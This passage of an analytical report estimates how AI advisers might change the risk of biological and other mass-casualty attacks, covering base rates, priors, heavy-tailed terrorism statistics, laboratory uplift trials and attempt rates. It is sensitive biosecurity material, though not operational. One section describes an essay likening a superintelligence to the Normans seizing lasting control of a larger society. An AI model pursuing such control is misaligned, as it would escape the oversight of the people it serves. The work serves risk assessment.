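The estimated rate also depends on the period. Six of the 17 events happened before 1500. Even if all six happened between AD 1 and 1500, the rate was only 0.4% a year, one-fifth of the rate since. Within the twentieth century, however, Steinhardt's figures show a falling rate. Using the 0.1% threshold, he counted 16 famines, major wars and epidemics in the first half of the century (32% a year) and three in the second (6% a year).

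To choose between periods, an analyst has to ask why their rates differ and whether the difference will last. Steinhardt thought the decline in famines plausibly came from better food production and storage, which he hoped would be permanent. He attributed the decline in wars to a peace that depended on American power and might be ending. The case for using the recent rate is therefore stronger for famines than for wars.

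Steinhardt argued that a new technology does not by itself justify a much higher estimate of the risk, because many technologies have appeared in the past and none had caused a catastrophe by his definition. This was his reply to people who object that modern technology makes old base rates meaningless. He would raise the estimate for a technology that shares properties with the causes of past catastrophes, such as the ability to copy itself or to coordinate in groups, and he thought AI had both.

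His count is a useful check on claims about the total risk to humanity, but it has little to do with AI advisers. All 17 events were wars, famines or epidemics, and none was an attack by a lone actor, so an analyst could not estimate an attempt rate from them.

### Analogies that give no rate

Writers on AI also use history more loosely. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen possible dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with historical cases, including the Norman conquest. At Hastings in 1066, a few thousand troops with better cavalry and tactics defeated the army of a much larger kingdom. The Normans then reorganised landholding, law and the church to keep power. The essay suggests that a superintelligence with a similar advantage in planning and coordination could gain lasting control from a small base.

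The Norman conquest shows that a small force with an advantage can take over a larger society, and it gives some idea of how. This is useful to someone who thinks it impossible. But the Normans, Cortés and Pizarro were chosen for the essay because they won, so their victories don't give a probability. Ten victories could come from 20 attempts or from 1,000. To calculate a rate, a historian would have to list every small, better-organised force that tried to conquer a larger society, including the little-known ones that lost.

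Even with a complete list, the analyst would have to argue that an AI system resembles an eleventh-century army closely enough for the rate to apply to it. The Aum case is also a single example, but it is closer to the threat it is used to assess, since both involve people trying to acquire a difficult skill.

### When nothing has happened

For many threats, the reference class contains no events. Suppose an analyst has a 50-year record with no events. Dividing zero by 50 gives an estimated rate of zero, but an event that hasn't happened yet can still be possible.

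The usual remedy is to start with a prior, an assumption about the rate made before looking at the record. Laplace's rule assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% a year is equally likely. After k events in n years, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if the analyst had seen one extra year with an event and one without. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and in effect adds half a year of each kind.

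| Method | Calculation for no events in 50 years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/52 | 1.9% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/51 | 1.0% |
| 95% upper bound | 1 − 0.05^(1/50) | about 6% |

Unlike the other two, the upper bound is the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well. If the true rate were about 6% a year, the chance of 50 years without an event would be only 5%, so higher rates fit the record poorly. Dividing three by the number of years gives a quick approximation of the bound.

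The two priors lead to estimates that differ by about a factor of two. For an event that would cost $1 trillion, the expected annual harm is $19 billion with one and $10 billion with the other, and nothing in the record favours either. The record also does little to distinguish between low rates. Fifty years without an event would occur 95% of the time if the annual rate were 0.1%, and 36% of the time if it were 2%. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely would therefore raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to 72%.

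These rules can also mislead when an analyst divides a threat into parts. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack and none has occurred in 50 years. Laplace's rule gives a 1.9% chance of an attack each year if it is applied to the whole group. If it is applied to each kind separately, each gets a 1.9% chance, and the chance of at least one attack rises to about 18% a year. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the extra risk comes entirely from making the same generous assumption ten times.

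A better approach is to look for evidence about the steps that lead to the event. Terrorists have not caused a biological catastrophe, but the two programmes that Bleek identified can be counted as attempts. If both fall within a 50-year record, the rate is 0.04 attempts a year. With no catastrophe in two attempts, Laplace's rule gives a 1/4 chance of success per attempt, and multiplying this by the rate gives a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. But two failures are weak evidence, since the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is 78%. Most of the 1% comes from the prior, and an analyst may well learn more from studying why Aum failed than from the calculation.

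The absence of human extinction from the historical record is not evidence that the risk was low. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that if terrorists had destroyed humanity, nobody would be alive to study it. Anyone who can look back over history will find that humanity has survived, whatever the risk was.

### Heavy tails

Averages are unreliable when a few events cause most of the damage. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist attack in Clauset and Woodard's data. Clauset and Woodard asked whether an attack of this size was an outlier or whether the record of smaller attacks should have led people to expect it.

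The answer depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly attacks become rarer as they become larger. Clauset and Woodard found that a power law fitted the data well. In their model, the probability of an attack that kills x people is proportional to x^(−α), and they estimated α at about 2.4. Each doubling of the death toll then makes attacks of at least that size about 2.6 times rarer. Attacks that kill at least 2,749 people, the figure they used for New York, are therefore about 11 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 500. If the tail were thin, with attacks becoming half as common with every 50 additional deaths, they would be more than 30 trillion times rarer.

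They made their estimate in four steps:

1. They removed the New York attack from the data, so that it could not influence the result.
2. They fitted a curve only to the larger attacks, usually those with at least ten deaths.
3. They drew thousands of new samples at random from the remaining attacks, refitted the curve each time and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths.
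4. They averaged the results.

With the basic power law, each deadly attack had a 0.0027% chance of being that large. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives 0.36 expected events of that size and about a 30% chance of at least one. The procedure was repeated with other curves.

| Curve fitted to the larger attacks | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, attacks with ten or more deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
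| Power law, cut-off estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests could not establish which curve was right, so Clauset and Woodard reported the whole range, 11–35%. The attack was not a freak event under any of the curves, but the estimates of its probability differ by a factor of three, even though the data included thousands of attacks. An estimate based on a handful of cases will probably be less precise.

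Heavy tails make H, the average harm, hard to estimate. If 99 attacks in 100 kill ten people and the other kills 10,000, the true average is about 110 deaths. But a record of 50 attacks has a 61% chance of containing none of the large ones, and an analyst who relied on such a record would estimate the average at ten. For attacks in which the attackers and the target came from different countries, Clauset and Woodard estimated α at 1.93. A power law with α of 2 or less has no finite average. In practice, population size or some other constraint limits the harm, so the estimate of H depends mostly on where the analyst sets that limit. Rare, very costly cyberattacks, such as the NotPetya malware of 2017, cause the same problem.

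Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of an attack this large somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021. With about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, the chance was 19–46%. With 400 a year it fell to 4–12%, and with 10,000 it rose to 64–94%. All three forecasts used the same curves and differed only in the number of attacks. An AI adviser that enabled more people to attack could therefore make an extreme event much more likely without making the average attack worse.

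The forecast would have been hard to refute, because in the middle case a decade with no such attack had a probability of 54–81%. Other statisticians questioned its assumptions when the paper appeared. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reported disagreement about how to model extreme events and whether terrorist attacks are independent. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) criticised predicting rare events from long-run history alone. Clauset and Woodard themselves said it would be foolish to assume in any strong sense that attacks are independent and conditions constant, though they thought the assumption reasonable for the whole world over several decades.

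The number of deadly attacks rose twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. The frequency of attacks seems to change much faster than the distribution of their sizes, so old data may be more reliable for estimating severity than frequency.

They also found that unconventional weapons have a heavier tail than guns, knives and explosives, but contributed less to the total risk because they were rarely used. An AI adviser might make their use more common.

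### What is missing from the record

When failed attempts stay secret, the formula's estimate of how often people try is too low and its estimate of how likely they are to succeed is too high, because successes are much harder to miss. Residents complained about one of Aum's releases in 1993, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. If the cult had given up in 1994, the 1993 attempt might never have come to light.

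Underestimating the rate of attempts and overestimating their chance of success can cancel out. Suppose there were ten attempts in 50 years, one of them successful, and investigators know of only four, including the success. The true figures are 0.2 attempts a year and a 10% chance of success, but the analyst estimates 0.08 attempts a year and a 25% chance. Both pairs multiply to 0.02 successes a year, so the estimate of past risk is correct.

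The estimate can go wrong when AI changes one of the terms. If an AI adviser raised the chance of success to 50% for everyone, the true rate would be 0.1 successes a year, but the analyst would calculate 0.04. If the adviser doubled the number of attempts without changing the chance of success, the analyst would calculate the correct rate, but from incorrect inputs. An analyst can test for this by adding a plausible number of hidden failures and seeing how much the result changes.

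Under-reporting of deaths makes past disasters look milder than they were. WHO compared excess deaths with reported COVID-19 deaths and found about one additional death for each reported one in 2020 and about nine in 2023, when countries were testing far less. Only about a fifth of the 61 million people who died from all causes in 2023 have a death record with useful information about the cause.

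Older records are presumably less complete. Steinhardt found that catastrophes of every type seemed to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines did, although better technology should have made them rarer, so he concluded that historians had probably missed many earlier events. Extending the record further back adds years faster than it adds known events, which biases the estimated rate downwards. Small events may also be missing more often than large ones. If the pattern in Steinhardt's deadlier catastrophes held down to the 0.1% threshold, there would be about 20 a century, but he found only eight. Either the pattern doesn't hold for smaller events or more than half of them are missing.

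Estimates based on past events can be too high or too low if conditions have since changed. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that advances in biotechnology let people with less education and experience do work that once required specialists, so Aum's record from the early 1990s may overstate how hard it would be for a similar group now. They also note that other experts consider the threat overblown because serious technical obstacles remain.

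Defences also change, and the historical record reflects their effects. Clauset and Woodard counted only attacks that took place, so their probabilities assume that governments will keep preventing attacks about as well as before. An AI adviser could undermine that assumption without weakening any defence, by increasing the number of plots. Suppose police can stop eight plots a year. If there are ten plots, two (20%) get through. If an adviser doubles the number of plots, 12 of the 20 (60%) get through, six times as many as before.

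## Estimating how many people an AI adviser would make capable

Past plots give some idea of what skilled people do when they try to cause mass harm, but they don't show how many people would be skilled enough if everyone could consult an AI adviser. An analyst therefore has to estimate the number of capable actors (N in the formula) twice, once for the world as it is and once for a world with the adviser. The difference is the number of people the adviser makes capable.

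### Counting by group

A virologist and a lawyer have very different chances of completing the same laboratory task, so analysts divide the population by training, as Righetti did in the GovAI estimate. For each group they estimate the share who could succeed today (p) and the share who could succeed with an AI adviser (q). If the group has G members, the adviser makes G × (q − p) of them capable. Adding up the groups gives the total:

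Newly capable people = Σ G × (q − p)

The figures in the next table are invented. They assume, for now, that everyone has the equipment, money and time they need.

| Group | People | Could succeed today | Could succeed with the adviser | Newly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 10,000 | 20% (2,000 people) | 60% (6,000) | 4,000 |
| People with a related degree | 1 million | 0.1% (1,000) | 1% (10,000) | 9,000 |
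| Other graduates | 50 million | 0.001% (500) | 0.05% (25,000) | 24,500 |
| Total | about 51 million | 3,500 | 41,000 | 37,500 |

The adviser raises the share of specialists who are capable by 40 percentage points and the share of other graduates who are capable by less than 0.05 points. But other graduates outnumber specialists 5,000 to one, so they make up about two-thirds of the newly capable people. Specialists' share of all capable people falls from more than half to about 15%.

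Group sizes are fairly easy to estimate from education statistics. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) cites an official figure of 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and Transformer puts American doctorates in these subjects at nearly 10,000 a year. Thirty years at those rates would produce about 4 million graduates and 300,000 people with doctorates. An analyst would then have to avoid counting anyone twice and allow for those who have not worked in a laboratory for decades.

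The shares are much harder to estimate, especially for the largest groups. Suppose researchers gave the adviser to 77 of the "other graduates" in the table. If the true success rate were 0.05%, there would be a 96% chance that none of them would succeed. If none did, the researchers could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below 3.8%. That would allow for up to 1.9 million capable people, when the true number is 25,000.

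Analysts can estimate how many people could complete a task by splitting it into steps that more people can complete, measuring the success rate at each step and multiplying the rates. This can give too low an estimate, because people who succeed at one step are usually more likely to succeed at the next. If a fifth of people can complete each of three steps, the share who can complete all three is 0.8% if the steps are independent, but 20% if the same people succeed at every step.

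### What different kinds of evidence measure

Karnofsky described an experiment that would answer the question directly. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and an AI model, and tell them to produce and release a real weapon. A control group would try without the model. Nobody could run this experiment, so researchers use safer, cheaper approximations that answer the question less directly.

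The costs below come from a 2026 post for METR by Righetti, who was also a senior author on the largest laboratory trial so far.

| Evidence | What it measures | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer benchmark (a standard test for AI models) | How many expert questions a model answers correctly | $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology tests, which researchers can reuse on new models | The user and the physical work |
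| Plan-writing exercise | How good a plan people can write with a model's help | Participants' and expert graders' time, but no laboratory | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Supervised laboratory trial with harmless substitutes | How many people complete comparable physical tasks | $1.9 million for the largest, and more than a year's work for a team of four | Getting hold of equipment and materials, and models released since |
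| Laboratory trial with a human expert as adviser | How much an AI could help if it advised as well as the expert | A laboratory trial plus the expert's time | Any differences between AI and human advice |

Benchmarks are quick to run, but they measure the model without its user. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports on a test of 322 difficult troubleshooting questions in virology. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Novices with language models scored 28%, about half of the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored alone. An analyst who used the models' own scores would credit novices with knowledge that they may not know how to get from a model.

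Benchmarks have also become less informative as models have improved. A model that does badly on easy questions probably can't guide a novice through a difficult task, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is harder to interpret because the model may still fail at tasks the test leaves out. METR notes that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so companies can no longer use low scores to rule out danger.

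Laboratory trials include the user and the physical work, but they are slow. Four leading models came out while Righetti and his colleagues were running theirs. He proposed holding such trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check how well the faster tests predict what people can do. This schedule would suit companies that can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but it wouldn't help with a release that nobody can reverse. Righetti thought a shortage of people who could organise trials was a bigger obstacle than money.

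Trials with a human expert in place of the AI can be run before the AI system exists. Karnofsky suggested giving some participants an expert adviser, who might communicate with them only by instant messaging, and comparing their results with those of people working without one. This would estimate q for an adviser as good as a human expert and set a standard for judging later AI systems. The estimate could be too low if an AI adviser knew more than any one expert, or too high if it made mistakes that an expert would not.

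### Early tests of design and planning

The Nth Country Experiment, described earlier, tested in the 1960s how far newly trained physicists could get in designing a nuclear weapon without classified information. A heavily redacted summary that the American government later released suggests that Livermore's experts judged the physicists' design credible.

The experiment is evidence about p, the share who could succeed without an adviser, but only for one highly trained group and one part of the work. The physicists did not have to build the weapon, obtain nuclear material, pay for anything or hide from the police. Even for that group and that part of the work, the evidence is weak, because one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above about 5%. No second team had a weapons expert to advise it, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate uplift.

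RAND, an American think tank, published an early test of uplift from language models in 2024. Christopher Mouton and two colleagues compared plans for biological attacks written by people with various levels of expertise. Some had only the internet, while others could also use one of two models. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than those written without AI, and plans written with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the models might have helped more without their safeguards. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

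### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on physical work. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They turned off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

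Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which supplies to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). But the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was on one of the core tasks, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group completed. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

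The main result does not settle whether AI helped. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so a couple more successes in either group would have changed the comparison. The 95% interval for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

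A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had much less power than they intended. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

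The trial is, however, evidence against the very large effects that many people expected. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people in the AI group would have been about one in a million. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, compared with 16% for the superforecasters. This is a reason to be cautious about specialists' estimates of q, because people who know a task well may forget how hard it is for a beginner.

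Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect was positive at 86%. This is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people succeeded.

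That interval is wide. If 1,000 people in a group could complete such a task today, the interval implies that between 740 and 2,620 could do so with an adviser. The ratio also applies to only one task, and causing a catastrophe takes many. For the core sequence of tasks, the same statistical model put the gain at 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the tasks had been independent, a gain of 1.4 times at each of three would have multiplied the number of people who complete all three by almost three.

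Half of the participants studied biological subjects, so they probably resemble the people with a related degree in the invented example more than the general population. Hong and colleagues also warned against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case, because models and people's skill in using them would both improve.

### Why the models did not help more

A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. It examined one core task in which people had to make some choices on a computer before starting the manual work. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

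The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, so up to 41% of those with a chance of success had succeeded. If all 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, without any improvement in manual skill. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right choices despite bad advice may also have been better at the rest of the work.

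Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find greater uplift. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues were more cautious. After learning the 2025 results, they gave a median forecast of 7% for the AI group if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

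### What developers and institutes reported in 2026

No results from a laboratory trial with 2026 models appear to be public yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, mentions only early-stage laboratory trials for more capable models. Most of the newer evidence concerns computer tasks and written plans, where uplift seems to be larger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the laboratory trial with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone.

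Trained people also write better plans with AI. Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with access to its models and 0.37 with the internet alone, though the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. In June 2026, the company's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a report on the models' abilities and risks) stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons.

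The statement about well-resourced actors is a company's assessment of its own product, and it does not translate directly into a number of newly capable people. Well-resourced actors are few, and some may already be capable. The statement does not support a larger N for novices, because it is about a different group. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

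*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological software, so they might reduce the expertise people need to use it. The RAND study called for further tests of whether agents can also carry out design work.

The result of an uplift test depends heavily on what the model is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for a biological task using either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model. The plans written with Beam scored lower. This is a reasonable test of whether releasing Beam would add to the risk, given that people could use Kimi K3 anyway, but the trial doesn't measure how much either model adds to what people could do with the internet alone.

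If every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, the number of capable people can grow greatly without any single test detecting it. Ten releases that each raise that number by 10% would together multiply it by 2.6. An analyst estimating the effect of AI as a whole needs a fixed baseline, such as the internet without language models, even if a company deciding on one release does not.

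### Can an adviser teach hands-on skill?

Those who doubt that AI could make many people capable of causing a catastrophe usually argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme may have lacked. On this view, improving written advice would make little difference to someone who had never done the work.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on which skills the task requires. Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, argue that people use the term for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Their estimates draw on the SecureBio scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years.

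| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but say that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. This is the most disputed part of their argument, and the 2026 trial has evidence for both sides. More than half of the internet group completed a task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But over 90% of both groups failed to complete the full core sequence, even with the equipment provided.

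If basic skills are easier to learn than people assumed, the number of capable people today is higher than they thought, but an AI adviser can also add less. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This is evidence against the claim that nobody can learn manual skills from a screen. It also means that some of the teaching is already available without AI and so doesn't count as uplift.

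Unlike an online video, an AI adviser could look at a learner's own work and respond to it, as Karnofsky imagined. The trial only partly tested such coaching, because 40% of the AI group never uploaded images, and a human expert would probably have asked to see their work. In the one task where the researchers checked, people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed. That is some evidence against image-based coaching, but people may have uploaded more images because they were struggling.

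Coaching of this kind requires a model that can interpret an untidy photograph of a real experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which may leave out the ambiguity of daily work. Its own benchmark consists of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. A good score would show that a model could recognise what had gone wrong, but not that a novice could then fix it.

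Expert judgement may be easier for an AI system to supply than manual skill. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to the publication Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because they cannot keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, whereas a language model can. Test results partly support him. Models do well on the virology troubleshooting questions, but *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found that they did comparatively worse on tasks that required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would think best.

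### Equipment, money and time

The participants in the 2026 trial did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and nobody was trying to stop them. Their success rates therefore estimate skill among people who already have everything else they need. To count capable actors, an analyst also has to estimate how many skilled people could get the equipment, money and time if they tried.

The estimate needs a separate access rate for each group, because specialists are much more likely to have a laboratory. Suppose 50% of the skilled specialists in the invented example could get what they needed, compared with 5% of skilled people with a related degree and 1% of other skilled graduates.

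| Group | Capable today | Capable with the adviser | Newly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| People with a related degree | 50 | 500 | 450 |
| Other graduates | 5 | 250 | 245 |
| Total | 1,055 | 3,750 | 2,695 |

The number of capable people now rises by a factor of 3.6, compared with almost twelve for skilled people. Specialists make up three-quarters of the newly capable, but were about a tenth of the newly skilled. A small gain in a large group outweighs a large gain among specialists only if enough of the large group can act on what they learn. Safeguards that make materials harder to get could therefore matter as much as safeguards on the AI system, and their effect would vary between groups.

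Forecasters seem to allow for such obstacles. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Given that result, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028 rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the risk from novices rose fivefold and all other risk stayed the same, novices would have accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3%. The other 0.2 points would come from other sources, including laboratory accidents, which the forecasters' definition covered.

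The count also depends on how much time people have. The AI group in the 2026 trial completed one task about six days sooner than the internet group. Six days can decide whether someone finishes within eight weeks, but they matter much less to someone who has a year. An adviser that only speeds up learning would therefore add many capable people under a short deadline and few under a long one, so an analyst has to use the same time limit for p and q. Karnofsky assumed a college-educated person with "a moderate amount of time and money". A trial that ends after two months may underestimate what such a person could do, with or without an adviser.

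## Estimating how many capable people would try

The number of capable people matters only if some of them try, and the attempt rate is much harder to measure. Researchers can test volunteers' abilities in a laboratory, but they cannot run a trial to find out how many people would use those abilities to kill.

### The chance of at least one attempt

If N people could cause an event and each has a probability p of trying in a given year, the chance that a particular person does not try is 1 − p. When people decide independently, the chance that nobody tries is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore:

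1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

Here p is the attempt rate, written as a in the basic formula. The approximation on the right is very accurate when p is small, and pN is the expected number of attempts a year.

With 10,000 capable people and an annual attempt rate of one in a million, the expected number of attempts a year, pN, is 0.01, and the chance of at least one is about 1%. With a million capable people at the same rate, pN is 1 and the chance is about 63%. The expected number of attempts rises a hundredfold, but the chance of at least one rises only about 63-fold, because several attempts would fall in some years and none in others. Expected annual harm depends on the expected number of attempts. The chance of at least one matters more for an event that could happen only once, such as the end of civilisation.

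The result changes much more if the newcomers' attempt rate differs from that of the people who were already capable. In every row below, an AI adviser raises the number of capable people from 10,000 to a million, and only the rate for the 990,000 newcomers varies.

| Newcomers' attempt rate, compared with the original group's | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
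| Zero | 0.01 | 1% |
| One-hundredth | 0.02 | 2% |
| One-tenth | 0.109 | 10% |
| The same | 1 | 63% |
| Ten times | 9.91 | over 99.9% |

An analyst therefore needs to know whether newcomers are more or less likely to try than existing experts, and people who have worked on the question disagree. Righetti's estimate for GovAI gives people with less training a lower attempt rate. An argument by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, implies that their rate could be higher.

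### Skill and intent

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that causing large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. Someone with the ability to cause an epidemic probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people, so ability and motive may be negatively correlated. An AI system that could guide anyone through the work would break this correlation by giving the ability to people who have the motive but lack the skill or discipline.

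Amodei acknowledges exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo also had skilled members. Amodei thinks such cases become huge stories because they are so unusual.

A hypothetical example shows how much a negative correlation between skill and intent could matter. In a country of 100 million adults, 100 people want to kill on a large scale and 10,000 have the skill to do it. If skill and intent were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.01. If skilled people were only one-tenth as likely as others to have the intent, the expected number would be 0.001. Giving everyone the skill would raise the number to 100. With the negative correlation, a 10,000-fold increase in skilled people would therefore produce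 a 100,000-fold increase in people with both skill and intent.

This argument is strongest if people with the motive lack only knowledge. Amodei's account of the typical expert also mentions discipline, which an adviser may not be able to supply. Someone who cannot keep to a plan for months might still fail with excellent advice. If so, the original link between skill and intent would partly remain even with an adviser available to everyone.

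The correlation is also hard to measure. Amodei's description of a typical expert is plausible, but he supports it with a few well-known cases and doesn't compare rates. Measuring the correlation would require comparing people with and without the skill who had seriously considered mass violence, and most of them would have good reason to hide it.

### Why there are so few attacks

David Manheim, the founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer was that most people don't want to commit terrorism and "they're busy". Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly said that experts with the skills don't necessarily want to use a biological weapon.

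Transformer supports this by pointing out that more people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

This gives a rough attempt rate, which depends on how many people count as capable. If all of the roughly 300,000 people with American doctorates in biology were capable throughout the last 25 years, and the letters were the only attempt, the rate was one attempt a year for every 7.5 million capable people. If only 1% were capable, it was one a year for every 75,000.

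Both versions give the same past average of 0.04 attempts a year, but they lead to different forecasts. If an AI adviser made another 100,000 people capable and they tried as often as the original group, they would add about 0.013 attempts a year at the lower rate and about 1.3 at the higher rate. For the same number of past attempts, the fewer people who had the skill, the more willing they must have been, on average, to use it. Overstating how hard an attack is today therefore leads to an overestimate of how many attacks the newcomers will attempt.

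The letters are also a poor match for the event an analyst wants to estimate. Counting an attempt to kill a few people as an attempt to cause a catastrophe makes the estimated rate too high, while missing attempts that failed in secret makes it too low.

Even people who have already decided on violence may not want a new kind of weapon. Amodei calls the gap between what AI makes possible and what violent people would do the best objection to his argument, and one that he has rarely seen others raise. He lists several reasons why biological attacks might not appeal to them:

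- an attacker would have a reasonable chance of becoming infected;
- such an attack does not fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people;
- it would be hard to direct it at particular victims;
- the work could take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience.

Chemical and biological attacks are rare in Clauset and Woodard's data, which fits this objection. Simple, familiar methods are more reliable for someone who wants to be sure of killing somebody, although guns and bombs seldom kill on the scale that some attackers say they want.

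The shares of people who would get past each obstacle multiply together. If 10,000 people a year seriously planned to attack strangers, 1% of them wanted mass death, 10% of those would choose an unfamiliar weapon and 10% of those would persist for months, only one person a year would remain. An AI adviser might not change how many people want mass death, but AI agents that did more of the work would require less persistence from their users. If that raised the final share from 10% to 50%, five people a year would remain. All these figures are invented, and the real shares may depend on one another, since a person who wants mass death above all else may also be unusually persistent.

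Amodei considers these obstacles "very flimsy protection" because the motives of disturbed individuals can change, and some attackers have already used language models, though not for biological attacks. Ideologically motivated terrorists can also be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He adds that even if a motive is extremely rare, it only has to arise once.

That last point can't support a safeguard without an estimate of how many capable people would try each year. If a million people are capable and one in a billion tries each year, there would be an attempt about once in a thousand years. If one in a million tries, there would be about one attempt a year. Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk when he adds up the chances over millions of people and a few years. In the example where newcomers are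 one-tenth as likely to try, the 10% yearly chance grows to about 42% over five years.

### People who want to end humanity or civilisation

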